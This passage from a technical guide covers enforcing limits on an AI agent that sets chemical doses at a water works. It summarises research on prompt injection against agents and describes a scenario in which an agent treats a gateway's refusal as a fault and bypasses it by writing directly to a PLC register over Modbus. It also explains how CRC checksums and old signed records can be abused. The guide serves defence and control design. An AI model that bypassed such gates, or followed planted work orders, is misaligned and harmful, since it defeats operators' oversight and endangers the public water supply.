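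| Safety trip system | Concentration at the tank outlet | 10.7 minutes after an order for 30 mg/L | Safety engineers | Any harm below the trip value, or altered trip logic |
| PLC logic | Setpoint, flow, operating mode and past changes | On the next program cycle, typically 10 to 100 milliseconds | Anyone who can program the PLC | A new program, or a command sent straight to the drive |
| Gateway in front of the PLC | Messages that pass through it, and any readings it receives | Before the command reaches the PLC | The gateway's administrators | Any other connection to the PLC |
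| Tool server | Requests that the agent makes through it | Before the command leaves the server | Its developers, and the agent if it can edit files there | Any other program that can write to the plant |
| Prompt | Anything that words can describe | While the model composes its answer, usually seconds | Its author and, in effect, anyone whose text the agent reads | Persuasive text, or a mistake by the model |

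Speed rarely determines where to enforce the limit on a dose that changes a few times an hour. But the damaging sequence in the Aurora generator test took less than a quarter of a second, so for machines like that generator, the check belongs in the relay that operates the breaker.

### Limits in the equipment

A small pump limits delivery as a mechanical stop does. If the water works fitted one that delivered at most 15 kg/h, the forged order for 30 mg/L would produce only 15 mg/L at full flow, and the outlet would never reach the trip value. At half flow, though, the same pump could still deliver 30 mg/L and cause a trip after 21 minutes. It would also be too small when demand is high. A dose of 14 mg/L takes 28 kg/h at 2,000 m³/h, the top of the flow meter's range, which is a good reason to buy a pump rated at 30 kg/h.

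A drive can hold the motor below a maximum speed. If the pump's delivery is proportional to its speed, a maximum of 47 percent limits delivery to 14 kg/h. The drive can also limit how quickly the speed changes, and the controller on a motorised valve can do the same for the valve's position. Neither device normally receives a water flow reading, so neither can calculate a dose.

The maximum speed is also a stored setting, and many drives accept new settings over the same cable that carries the speed commands. With such a drive, anyone who controls the PLC can raise the maximum from 47 to 100 percent and then command full speed.

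### Why the trip system cannot be the gate

The trip responds to an overdose from any cause, even a worker who has left the pump running by hand. It does not replace a separate gate, because many harmful commands never bring the outlet to 16 mg/L.

At a dose of 15 mg/L, the outlet stays above the engineers' maximum indefinitely without a trip. At 2 mg/L, it falls below the minimum after 21 minutes and stays there, and the trip's only action, closing the caustic valve, would worsen the shortfall. At full flow, the pump can produce doses from 0 to 30 mg/L, and the signed range forbids 22 mg/L of that. The trip never acts in 8 mg/L of the forbidden portion, from 0 to 6 and from 14 to 16. The trip also doesn't prevent a normal dose from being sent into a pipe that a technician has opened.

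The gate also cannot replace the trip. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as refineries and chemical plants. IEC 61511 requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the trip system, and independent enough that a control system failure cannot undermine the protection. An owner who does not separate them must build and manage the control system to the safety standard as well. The two systems may share some devices, but if a single failure could both create the danger and disable the protection against it, the owner must first show by analysis that the risk is acceptable.

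The standards also limit how much risk reduction can be credited to a control system. They grade safety functions by integrity level. A level 1 function reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a level 2 function by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A control system that does not meet the safety standard can be credited with a factor of 10 at most. That limit applies to a gate in an ordinary PLC or gateway, however good its signatures are.

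Suppose the agent sends one dangerous overdose command a year. If the gate reduces these by a factor of 10, one reaches the trip every ten years. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the expected rate is one overdose in 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that the gate and the trip fail at random and independently, which does not hold if an intruder can reach both.

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used malicious software now known as Triton to load their own code onto the plant's safety controllers. They did this from the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. The controllers were separate devices from the control system, as the standards require, but the intruders could reach them from other networks through the workstation. Each controller also had a key switch to block program changes, but somebody had left it in the "program" position.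 The controllers detected a fault caused by the intruders' code and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

It is unclear what the intruders planned to do next. With control of the safety controllers, they could have kept the trips from acting while they pushed the process into danger, or shut the plant down whenever they liked. Either way, the plant could no longer rely on the safety controllers for protection, even though they were separate hardware.

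Triton is also a reason not to store the agent's limits in the trip controller, even though it may look like the most dependable computer on the site. Every new limit record would need a route into that controller, and changing the maximum from 14 to 15 mg/L would become a modification to the safety system, which requires formal review. The water works keeps the trip's logic, sensor and valve separate from the gate and connects none of them to a network.

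### PLC logic, and agents that write it

The PLC has most of the information needed to enforce the limits. It already receives the flow and the operating mode, and it can store past changes. A range check in its program also applies to every setpoint, whether it comes from the agent, an operator's screen or an intruder's laptop.

The check is part of the PLC program, however, so anyone who can load a new program can leave it out. An agent with that access could remove the check even if nobody has attacked the agent. For example, if an engineer asks it to simplify the dosing program, it may delete the comparison with 14 mg/L because SCADA appears to make the same comparison already. If the PLC program also checks the limit record's signature, a new program can leave out that check too.

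Agents that program PLCs already exist. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe one that works on a small demonstration plant, which sorts metal discs by colour. They gave it four levels of access:

1. At the advisory level, the agent only answers questions in text.
2. At the code level, it writes a program on request and displays it.
3. At the compilation level, the engineer has a server translate the program and report errors.
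4. At the deployment level, the engineer explicitly confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

The consequences of a mistake grow with each level, so the engineer has to start every step that could affect the machine. In the demonstration, the agent wrote a sorting sequence, the engineer compiled and then deployed it, and the plant ran it.

The protection depends on what the engineer notices before confirming. A program without a dose limit still compiles, because compilation checks whether the code follows the rules of the language. Kersting and Benndorf say that testing whether a program works correctly requires real hardware or an expert's review. In their example, the engineer deploying the program could choose to delete the values stored in the PLC. At the water works, that choice could erase the record of the last 24 hours' dose increases if the PLC held it. An agent that had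 used up its daily allowance at 13 mg/L could then raise the dose to 14 mg/L on the same day.

Graduated access is safer when something outside the agent's software enforces the last level. A key switch on the PLC can block new programs until somebody turns it, provided that people turn it back afterwards. Some PLCs can also require a signature on the program, and the signing key can stay off any computer the agent uses. At the water works, the agent that adjusts the dose has no programming access, and a separate coding assistant may compile programs but cannot deploy them.

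### A gateway and the route around it

A gateway is a separate computer on the network between the agent and the PLC. It can block a command before the PLC receives it, and reprogramming the PLC does not change the gateway's rules.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend a gateway for agents that operate instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The gateway would let an agent read a named list of control values and write only to those that a particular task needs. The facility could also use it to log the agent's traffic and limit its rate. They consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, because changes to the agent's code cannot lift the restriction. They prefer to enforce physical limits, such as speed and travel, in the firmware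 or control layer wherever possible.

The gateway's advantage disappears if the agent's computer has another connection to the same equipment. For example, many PLCs still use Modbus, a protocol from 1979 whose standard messages have no field for a password or a signature. A Modbus device keeps its values in numbered registers. Suppose register 40 in the water works' PLC holds the dose setpoint in tenths of a milligram per litre, so that 100 means 10 mg/L. A message to change it contains little more than the device's number, a code for "write one register", the register's number and the new value.

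If the PLC also accepts Modbus connections from the plant network, the forged work order can succeed as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway for 30 mg/L, and the gateway refuses.
2. A program on the agent's computer connects directly to the PLC and writes 300 to register 40.
3. The PLC accepts the value just as it would from the gateway, and the pump goes to full speed.

The gateway has worked correctly throughout. Its log shows one refused command, so an operator who relies on it will believe the dose never changed.

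The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this. If it can run its own code and believes the work order, it may treat the refusal as a technical fault and look for another way to finish the job. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), a SecurityWeek article, reports on a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

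A firewall rule that lets only the gateway's address connect to the PLC helps, but another computer on the same network may be able to adopt that address. A more dependable option is to use a gateway with two physical network ports and connect the PLC only to one of them. A newer version of Modbus can check certificates, though many older PLCs do not support it.

To prevent such failures, **the gate must be the last component that can refuse a command on every route to the equipment.** Components beyond the gate carry out whatever they receive, so a command that enters there is not checked. The trip still acts later, but it responds to the concentration in the water rather than to the command.

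To apply the rule, the engineers can draw every device as a point and every connection as a line. The gate is in the right place if removing it from the drawing leaves no route from the agent, or from anything the agent can control, to the pump. A gate closer to the pump leaves fewer routes to close but has less information. A check in the drive, for example, has very few routes around it but cannot calculate the dose.

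### The tool server

The safety layer that Joo and Kim tested at the Korean air-drying plant is a check of this kind. Such a check is easy to build because the developers control the program, and it can return a clear reason for each refusal.

An enforcement point covers only the commands that pass through it. At the Korean plant, operators can also change setpoints from the supervisory software. Joo and Kim tested their agents' diagnostic skills on real incidents, one of which was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. Nobody else sent commands to the plant during the live runs, so the experiment did not test what happens when commands also arrive by another route.

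Du and colleagues describe the same gap at their facility. A lock in the agent's software can stop two of the agent's commands from colliding, but it cannot stop a second program that connects to the instrument directly. They therefore want the lock at the point closest to the instrument that agents, the screens people use and automation scripts all share. They also advise that scripts supplied to an agent use the controlled interface and never open their own connections. An agent that can write and run code could still bypass that interface, so they recommend running its code under an account with few privileges, restricted file access, and network access only to approved services.

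If the agent can edit files on the tool server, it can change the limit. The server should therefore run on a different computer from the agent's code, or at least under an account that the agent cannot use. Passwords for the plant should stay on the server, because an agent that has them can send commands without going through the server.

### The prompt

The prompt is the text that gives an agent its task and rules. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a water-treatment agent whose prompt lists alarm thresholds, the equipment it may use and prohibited actions. A separate step evaluates each strategy the agent proposes. Putting the limits in the prompt should reduce refusals at the gate. But the model may misread or misapply a written rule, and Du and colleagues conclude that prompts are not enforceable safety boundaries. A forged work order can also override the rules.

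How often planted instructions work depends on the model and the attack. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people tried to plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it.

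The participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that an outsider at the water works would probably lack. But successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, and if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Newer models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. They succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic, which makes these models, says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of this kind. Even so, 2 percent is a high failure rate for a safety limit. If a utility ran such an agent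 at forty sites and each faced a similar series of attacks, the chance of at least one success would be about 55 percent, assuming the outcomes were independent. In practice, text that succeeded at one site might well succeed at all forty, because they would run the same model.

The forged work order is also harder to recognise than most planted instructions, because it contains no instruction to ignore the agent's rules, only a request for a dose that fits its false laboratory result. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested similar attacks in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. They had five models produce industrial documents, such as quality reports and maintenance work orders, and planted instructions either in the source documents or at the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1 percent of the attacks succeeded. Instructions to replace true data with false data succeeded most often,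 reaching 97 percent in maintenance work orders.

The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, almost never obeyed an instruction to override its task, leak information or change the document's format, but it inserted false data in 45 percent of the trials that asked for it. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction to a fact looks more like an ordinary request than an order to ignore instructions does. Their documents were synthetic, no model sent commands to a plant, and three of the five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the best current agents would behave. The gap between the Claude model's results on false data and on the other attacks is more worrying, because a model that resists obvious attacks may still follow a malicious instruction written as a plausible work order.

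*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to plant operation. It put teams of five agents in charge of a simplified, text-based simulation of a nuclear control room and sent them misleading messages over as many as ten turns. When the same 149 recorded attacks were replayed against four models, each model lost a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 percent of sessions. In a separate experiment, an attacking program wrote new messages for each of two models, and the rates were 24 and 38 percent. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, but the higher rates suggest that replaying old attacks can make an agent look safer than it is.

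A second model is not a reliable gate either. Lee and colleagues added an AI safety adviser to each team in one configuration with 72 sessions per model. Losses fell from 20.8 to 1.4 percent with GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 33.3 to 43.1 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose adviser often approved requests that falsely claimed authority. Each configuration ran with only one random seed, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

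The same study offers only limited support for checks in ordinary code. Attempts to hide one kind of alarm from those two models had little success, which Lee and colleagues credit to a hard-coded lock. That explanation is doubtful because the lock was off in half the configurations and the same type of attack succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions against another model. The better reason to use ordinary code is still that a message's wording cannot affect it.

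### What the government guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies reached a similar conclusion in joint guidance published in December 2025. They warn against using language models for safety decisions and state that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where a process depends on AI, they want a way to return it to conventional automation or manual control.

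The guidance is voluntary and leaves room for judgement about how closely a person must be involved. The gate addresses the guidance's main concern, since people choose the limits and a plain program applies them. But the agent at the water works still changes the dose without anyone's approval. A cautious utility could have an operator confirm every change, but an operator who confirms several an hour may stop reading them. Alternatively, it could require confirmation only for unusual changes and rely on the gate for the rest.

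The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant network and give AI systems no persistent access into it. An agent that only recommends a dose can work that way, but one that sets the dose needs a route in. The works can restrict that route to setpoint requests sent to the gate, but this still departs from the agencies' preferred design.

### A placement for the water works

The engineers put the gate in its own small controller, in the same locked cabinet as the PLC. One of the gate's two network ports connects to SCADA and the other to the PLC, which has no other network connection.

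They considered putting the gate inside the PLC, which would have avoided a separate device. But their PLC is too old to check signatures quickly, and engineers change its program several times a year and could accidentally damage the gate each time. They also considered putting the gate between the PLC and the drive, where it would have caught commands even from a badly reprogrammed PLC. But the commands there are motor speeds, which the control loop corrects continually, so a limit on step size or waiting time would have applied to the loop's ordinary corrections as well as the agent's changes.

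Enforcement at the chosen position therefore depends on the PLC and the drive carrying out the approved setpoint, and the engineers have to block every way to command or alter either device directly.

| Route | How the works closes it |
|---|---|
| Modbus messages from the plant network to the PLC | The PLC's only network cable goes to the gate, which forwards only approved setpoints |
| Setpoints that operators enter in SCADA | These pass through the gate too |
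| New programs and forced values in the PLC | The key switch stays in "run", and engineers connect a laptop at the cabinet when they need to make a change |
| Spare ports and remote-access modems on the PLC | Technicians remove the modems and block the ports |
| Speed commands and settings sent to the drive | A dedicated wire carries the speed signal, the drive's network socket stays empty, and a password protects its keypad |
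| The hand switch that runs the pump without the PLC | It is in the locked cabinet, and turning it sets off an alarm |
| Scaling and calibration of the flow meter | The agent has no access to them, and the meter has a write-protect switch |
| The gate's own software and settings | The agent has no account on the gate, and the gate runs only signed software |
| The trip system's program | It has its own programming laptop, no network connection and a key switch that stays in "run" |

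The hand switch has to stay, because operators may need to run the pump when the gate or the PLC has failed. A technician finds the other routes by tracing each cable into the PLC and the drive, because network drawings are unreliable. New routes can also appear later, so technicians physically block the spare ports. Otherwise, a contractor could plug in a modem to watch the pump from home, and anyone who reached the modem could write to register 40 without going through the gate.

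## Signing the limits and loading them into the controller

The gate is in its locked cabinet, and the engineers have blocked every other route to the pump, but the gate has no limits to enforce yet. The engineers have to write their decisions into a limit record, sign it and load it in a way that lets the gate reject a forged, damaged or outdated record.

### The limit record

The record in force at the water works is number 8.

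| Field | Content of record 8 |
|---|---|
| Type and format | Limit record, format 1 |
| Version | 8 |
| Device | The serial number of this gate |
| Tag | Caustic dose setpoint, register 40 in the PLC |
| Unit and scale | Tenths of a milligram per litre, so 100 means 10 mg/L |
| Range | 60 to 140 |
| Largest step | 10 |
| Waiting time | 600 seconds between changes |
| Cumulative limit | Increases of 30 in any 86,400 seconds, counted only above the reference dose |
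| Reference dose | 100 |
| Operating mode | Normal production |
| Flow reading | 0 to 2,000 m³/h for 4 to 20 mA, at most 10 seconds old |
| Order | Water must be flowing before dosing starts |
| Issuer | Any two of the utility's three key holders |
| Expiry | A date, after which the gate needs a newer record |

The record includes the unit and scale because the number 140 is ambiguous without them. If an engineer later reprogrammed the PLC to store hundredths of a milligram, a limit of 140 would allow only 1.4 mg/L, and a limit written in hundredths for an unchanged PLC would allow ten times too much. The serial number stops an intruder from loading a genuine record from another of the utility's works, where a larger tank may justify a higher maximum. The gate refuses commands to any tag that the record doesn't list, so forgetting to list a tag can't leave it without a limit.

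### One exact encoding

A signature covers the exact bytes of a record, not their meaning. The same limit could appear in a text file as 14, 14.0 or 1.4e1, and each version would have a different hash. If the signing computer wrote one form and the gate's software converted it to another before checking the signature, the gate would reject the record even though the limit was unchanged.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the format allowed a field to appear twice, and a file gave the maximum first as 140 and then as 300. If the program that displays the file to the key holders used the first value and the gate's program used the last, the key holders would see 14 mg/L but the gate would enforce 30 mg/L. The signature would still be valid for the whole file.

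The engineers therefore allow only one encoding for each record. Every field appears once, in a fixed order, and every number is a fixed-length integer. The gate checks the signature on the bytes exactly as they arrive and rejects any file that departs from the format. The first field gives the record's type, so nobody can pass off another document signed by the same people, such as a software release, as a limit record.

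### Signing and loading

A new record goes through eight steps.

1. The chief engineer enters the values on a computer with no network connection, and a program writes them out in the permitted encoding.
2. The program computes the file's hash and prints it beside the values.
3. Two of the three key holders check the values and sign the file, each with a separate hardware key store.
4. A technician carries the file and signatures to a networked computer on a memory stick and sends them to the gate.
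5. The gate checks the format, its own serial number and both signatures.
6. It compares the record's version with its version counter and refuses the record unless the version is higher.
7. It stores the record, raises the counter and begins to apply the new limits.
8. It returns a receipt with the version and hash of the active record, which the chief engineer compares with the printout.

Requiring two holders to sign protects against a stolen key, and having three lets the works issue a record when one is away. If each holder is unavailable a tenth of the time, at least two of the three are available 97 percent of the time, whereas with only two holders, both would be available 81 percent of the time. The gate has to count different keys rather than signatures, or one holder could approve a record by signing it twice.

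A second signature can also catch a typing error, such as 41 for 14, but only if the second holder checks the numbers carefully. At the water works, the second holder types the limits again from the engineers' calculation, and the program compares the two entries. The program also recalculates the highest setpoint at which instrument errors cannot cause a trip, which is 14.3 mg/L, and warns the holders about any maximum above that. Neither check catches an error in the calculation itself.

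The transfer doesn't have to be secret or trustworthy, because altering the file invalidates the signatures. An intruder who controls the network can still block the file, which would leave the old limits in force while the engineers think they have changed them. The receipt lets the engineers detect this. The gate signs it with its own private key and includes a random number from the chief engineer's request, so the intruder can't forge a receipt or replay an old one.

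The gate also has to survive a power failure during activation. It stores the new record beside the old one, then raises the counter, and after any restart uses the stored record whose version equals the counter. If it raised the counter to 8 before storing record 8, a power failure between the two steps could leave it with no record it would accept. If it applied record 8 while the counter was still at 7, a restart could bring back record 7.

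When a new record is loaded, the gate must keep its history of the past 24 hours' increases, because otherwise each record would give the agent a fresh allowance. The gate must also compare the dose already in force with the new range. If the dose is 18 mg/L and the new maximum is 14 mg/L, the gate lowers the setpoint to 14 mg/L instead of waiting for the agent's next command.

### An old record with a valid signature

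Record 7 allowed a dose of 18 mg/L so that the engineers could measure how well the tank mixes. It also allowed a single step of 8 mg/L and a matching cumulative increase. The engineers raised the dose from 10 to 18 mg/L for 20 minutes and watched the concentration at the outlet, which peaked at 13.9 mg/L. After the trial, the key holders signed record 8, which restored the old limits.

Record 7 is still intact, and the signatures of the two holders who approved it are still valid. An intruder who finds a copy in a backup folder can send it to the gate. Without a version counter, the gate would load it, and a new forged work order could then succeed. An order for 18 mg/L would take the outlet past 14 mg/L in 21 minutes and trip the caustic valve in 42 minutes, while an order for 15 mg/L would never trip the valve.

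The gate rejects record 7 because its number is not higher than the counter, which is at 8. If the engineers want to repeat the trial, the holders sign the same values again as record 9. An expiry date on record 7 would also have helped, if the gate's clock was right.

The counter has to be in hardware that can only count upwards, such as a security chip or a row of fuses that the gate burns one at a time. If it were a number in an ordinary file, anyone who restored an old copy of the gate's memory would also restore the old count. A spare gate's counter starts at zero, so it would not rule out record 7, but the spare would still reject that record because it contains the original gate's serial number.

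Because the counter can't go down, if the holders mistakenly signed a record with the highest number the counter can store, the gate could never accept another. The gate therefore refuses any record more than ten versions ahead.

### Checksums that go by the name of signatures

The safety trip's controller already displays a checksum, a short number that its engineering software computes from the safety program and calls a signature. Engineers compare it with the number on the acceptance certificate to confirm that nobody has loaded a different program by mistake. PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries safety messages such as emergency stops over ordinary plant networks, adds a similar checksum to each message.

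These checksums detect random damage well. A 32-bit checksum misses it about once in four billion cases. But checksums use no private key, so an intruder who changes the data can also compute a matching checksum.

A common type, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), makes this especially easy. It treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. For two messages of equal length,

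CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ L(d),

where m is the message, d marks the bits to flip, ⊕ flips them, and L(d) depends only on d. Take a four-bit CRC with the divisor 10011. The number 14 is 00001110 in binary, and its checksum is 0001. To turn 14 into 30, an intruder flips one bit, which gives 00011110. For that bit, L(d) is 0101, so the intruder flips the same two bits of the checksum and gets 0100, the correct checksum for 30.

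PROFIsafe calculates its checksum using some values that it doesn't send, including a message counter. This detects lost and misdirected messages, but it doesn't stop an intruder from altering a message in transit. The hidden values are the same before and after the change, so they cancel out when the intruder calculates the new checksum, and the intruder doesn't need to know them. Johan Åkerberg and Mats Björkman showed in 2009 that an attacker on the network could change PROFIsafe's safety data without any of the protocol's checks detecting it.

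The water works keeps the checksum on its trip program because it catches accidental changes, which are common, and takes no effort to check. The checksum can't show who approved the program, so the water works relies on the trip controller's key switch and lack of a network connection for that.

### Protecting the gate's own checks

An intruder who cannot forge a signature may try to replace the program that checks it, or the public keys it uses. Verified boot protects the program. When the gate starts, code in read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on a small loading program, using a public key whose hash the manufacturer wrote permanently into the chip. The loading program then checks the gate's main program. Before passing any command, the main program reads the three holders' public keys and checks the stored limit record again, so an edit made while the power was off will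 not take effect.

The manufacturer can't build the holders' keys into its software because every utility has different ones. At the water works, the keys are stored in a part of the memory that the gate can write only while a technician turns a switch inside the cabinet. When a key holder retires, somebody has to visit the site to replace the key. Allowing remote replacement with a file signed by the other two holders would let a thief with two keys lock the real holders out of forty works in an afternoon.

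Old software poses the same problem as old limit records. A version of the gate's program with a known flaw still has the manufacturer's valid signature, so the gate needs a second version counter for its software. The plant also depends on how well the manufacturer guards its key, because anyone who steals it can sign a gate program that accepts any record.

### The Siemens key

Siemens, one of the largest makers of PLCs, once built the same private key into all the controllers in a product family. SoS-VO's *Hackers Can Extract Private Encryption Keys and Completely Takeover Siemens Industrial Devices* explains that the company did this about ten years before the key was exposed, to spare customers from managing keys when industrial systems had no tools for it.

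In 2022, researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the key. They used an earlier flaw in the S7-1200 and S7-1500 lines to bypass the memory protection of a running PLC and execute their own code. Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* states that an attacker with the key would have full control over every PLC in the affected line. CISA's official advisory, *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families*, says more cautiously that an attacker could find the key by working offline on a single controller, then read protected configuration data and attack an older form of communication with engineers' and operators' computers. This is closer to Claroty's account than it seems, because engineers use that communication to program the PLC.

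Siemens replaced the fixed key with keys that change, according to Duo's *Hardcoded Private Key Leads to Full Control of Some Siemens PLCs*. But each owner had to install the update, and many plants avoid updating a controller that works.

The gate at the water works holds no key that can sign a limit record. An intruder who buys a second-hand gate and takes it apart will find three public keys and the private key that gate used to sign its receipts. The intruder could then forge receipts from that gate, but not from the utility's other 39.

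Claroty's method still shows a risk to the gate. Someone who can run code in the gate's memory can change the limit from 140 to 300 after the gate has checked the signature, without forging a record. Neither the signature nor verified boot prevents this. The engineers can only keep the gate's program small, update it when the manufacturer fixes a flaw, and give outsiders as few ways as possible to send it data.

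### Keeping the agent away from the signing keys

Somebody has to renew each record every year by copying the old values, increasing the version number, setting a new expiry date and collecting two signatures. This is dull work that an agent could easily do. Letting the agent request the signatures may seem harmless if the keys are in hardware that never releases them.

Sambrook and Sovio, of a Huawei hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, tested arrangements of this kind in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026). They gave language-model agents a tool that signed documents with a key the agents could not read, then planted instructions in the material the agents processed. With no other protection, three models signed the attacker's file instead of the intended one in 16 of 72 trials. In another 36 trials, the planted text told them to sign an extra file first, and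 this succeeded twice. The key never leaked, but the attacks could succeed without it because the hardware signed whatever arrived through an authorised session.

The attacks succeeded 18.1 percent of the time, counting eight successful thefts in 36 trials where the key was an ordinary file. With all of Sambrook and Sovio's protections in place, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The most important protection is that a person stores the hash of the document the agent is supposed to have signed before the agent reads anything, and a plain program refuses to sign anything else. A different document has a different hash, so the absence of successful attacks follows from the design, and the test mainly confirms that the program works.

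In Sambrook and Sovio's tests without a stored hash, a second AI model compared each request with the user's original instruction to sign a file called contract.txt. When the attacker's file was named appendix_b.txt, no attack succeeded in 60 trials. When they renamed it contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the second model blocked nothing in 60 trials, and attacks succeeded about as often as they did without that model. The model received the file's name and size but not its contents, so a believable name was enough to get the file past it.

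The proposed solution for such cases is to ask a person every time. In the attack tests of that rule, nobody was there to answer, so each request timed out and the program counted it as blocked. The results show that the request goes to a person, but they don't show whether the person would notice anything wrong with it.

A request to sign "record_9_annual_renewal" would look as believable as the renamed contract, even if its maximum were 180 instead of 140. Key holders who had approved thirty identical renewals would probably approve this one too, so an attacker would imitate a routine request.

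At the water works, the agent has no access to the signing keys. It may write to the chief engineer to explain why a higher maximum would help in spring. If the engineers agree, the chief engineer types the new value into the offline computer, and the program never reads a file that the agent produced. If the utility issues three records a year for each of forty works, and two key holders each spend ten minutes on every record, the signing takes 40 working hours a year.

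The holders also use these keys for nothing else. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if ordinary software on a computer can reach the same key directly, an agent that can run commands there can use this alternate path to get signatures without passing any of the checks.

### Trains that brake whatever the driver does

Railways have used authenticated limits for years. In the European Train Control System, a control centre sends each train a *movement authority*, which permits it to travel a certain distance at a certain speed. A computer on the train continually checks whether the train can still stop in time. If the driver goes too fast, the computer applies the brakes, whatever the driver does with the controls. The driver corresponds to the AI agent, and the computer corresponds to the gate.

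A forged authority could send a train onto track that another train occupies. *TRAKS* (Thomas, 2018), a proposal for managing the system's keys, describes how the EuroRadio protocol guards against this by adding a message authentication code to each message. The train accepts only messages with a valid code, except for a few high-priority ones that need none. Exempting emergency stops is reasonable on a railway, because a forged stop command delays passengers but leaves the train stationary. The same exemption would be a poor rule for the water works, where a forged order to stop the dosing would leave the town with corrosive water.

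These codes need shared secret keys. *TRAKS* puts the number of keys at tens of thousands, and staff distribute them on portable media. Public-key signatures would remove most of that work.

The code is also dated. It is 64 bits long and uses a strengthened form of DES, a cipher from the 1970s. In *An attack against message authentication in the ERTMS train to trackside communication*, Chothia, Ordean and colleagues (2017) describe a new attack that starts from a *collision*, two different messages with the same code. Among n messages under one key, the chance of a collision is roughly n²/2⁶⁵, which reaches 1 percent after about 600 million messages. A collision lets the attacker test guesses for one part of the key separately from the rest, which makes the search far shorter.

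A single train's session contains far fewer messages than that, so an attacker would have to record a great many sessions until one happened to contain a collision. Chothia and colleagues also had to combine the collision with known weaknesses in the railway's radio encryption and flaws in the train messages' design. The danger to a particular train was small. With a 128-bit code, the same 1 percent chance of a collision would take more than two billion billion messages, but the railways cannot simply switch to one, because every train and control centre has to change together, across borders.

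### An algorithm for twenty years

The water works will face the same problem if it chooses badly now, because a gate it installs in 2026 may still be running in 2046. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, gives the sizes for RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-44 in this table; the others follow from the published standards.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Work to check one signature | Can a large quantum computer forge it? |
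|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | Moderate | Yes |
| ECDSA (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Moderate | Yes |
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | Small | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Moderate, with more memory | Not by any known practical method |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Moderate, with more memory | Not by any known practical method |
| SLH-DSA-128s (hash-based) | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | About 2,000 hashes | Not by any known practical method |
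| LMS (hash-based, 1,024 signatures per key) | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | About 4,300 hashes | Not by any known practical method |

Ed25519 and ECDSA both use elliptic curves, a type of equation whose points are easy to combine but hard to separate again. Both schemes suit small devices and frequent messages, such as signed sensor readings. For a limit record, the differences in size and speed hardly matter, because the gate checks the record only when it arrives and at each restart, and even a modest processor can check any of these signatures in under a second. The choice depends more on which scheme will still be secure late in the gate's service life.

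RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. The public key contains a large product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. In September 2026, two people broke the public factoring record within 16 days, both with the help of AI coding agents. Weis (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to find the two factors of an 896-bit number and published them in *RSA-896*. In November, Google's agents reduced the cost of forging signatures from 1,024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). A plant with an old controller that still trusts such a key should plan to replace it. Conventional computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys, according to both Kovacs and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

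On 2 December 2026, three US agencies made a more worrying but less detailed announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to algorithms that resist quantum computers, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

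The agencies did not publish the discoveries, so outsiders can only guess which algorithms they concern. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed, advising people to assume that anything with RSA or elliptic curves is affected. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other specialists said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended moving quickly.

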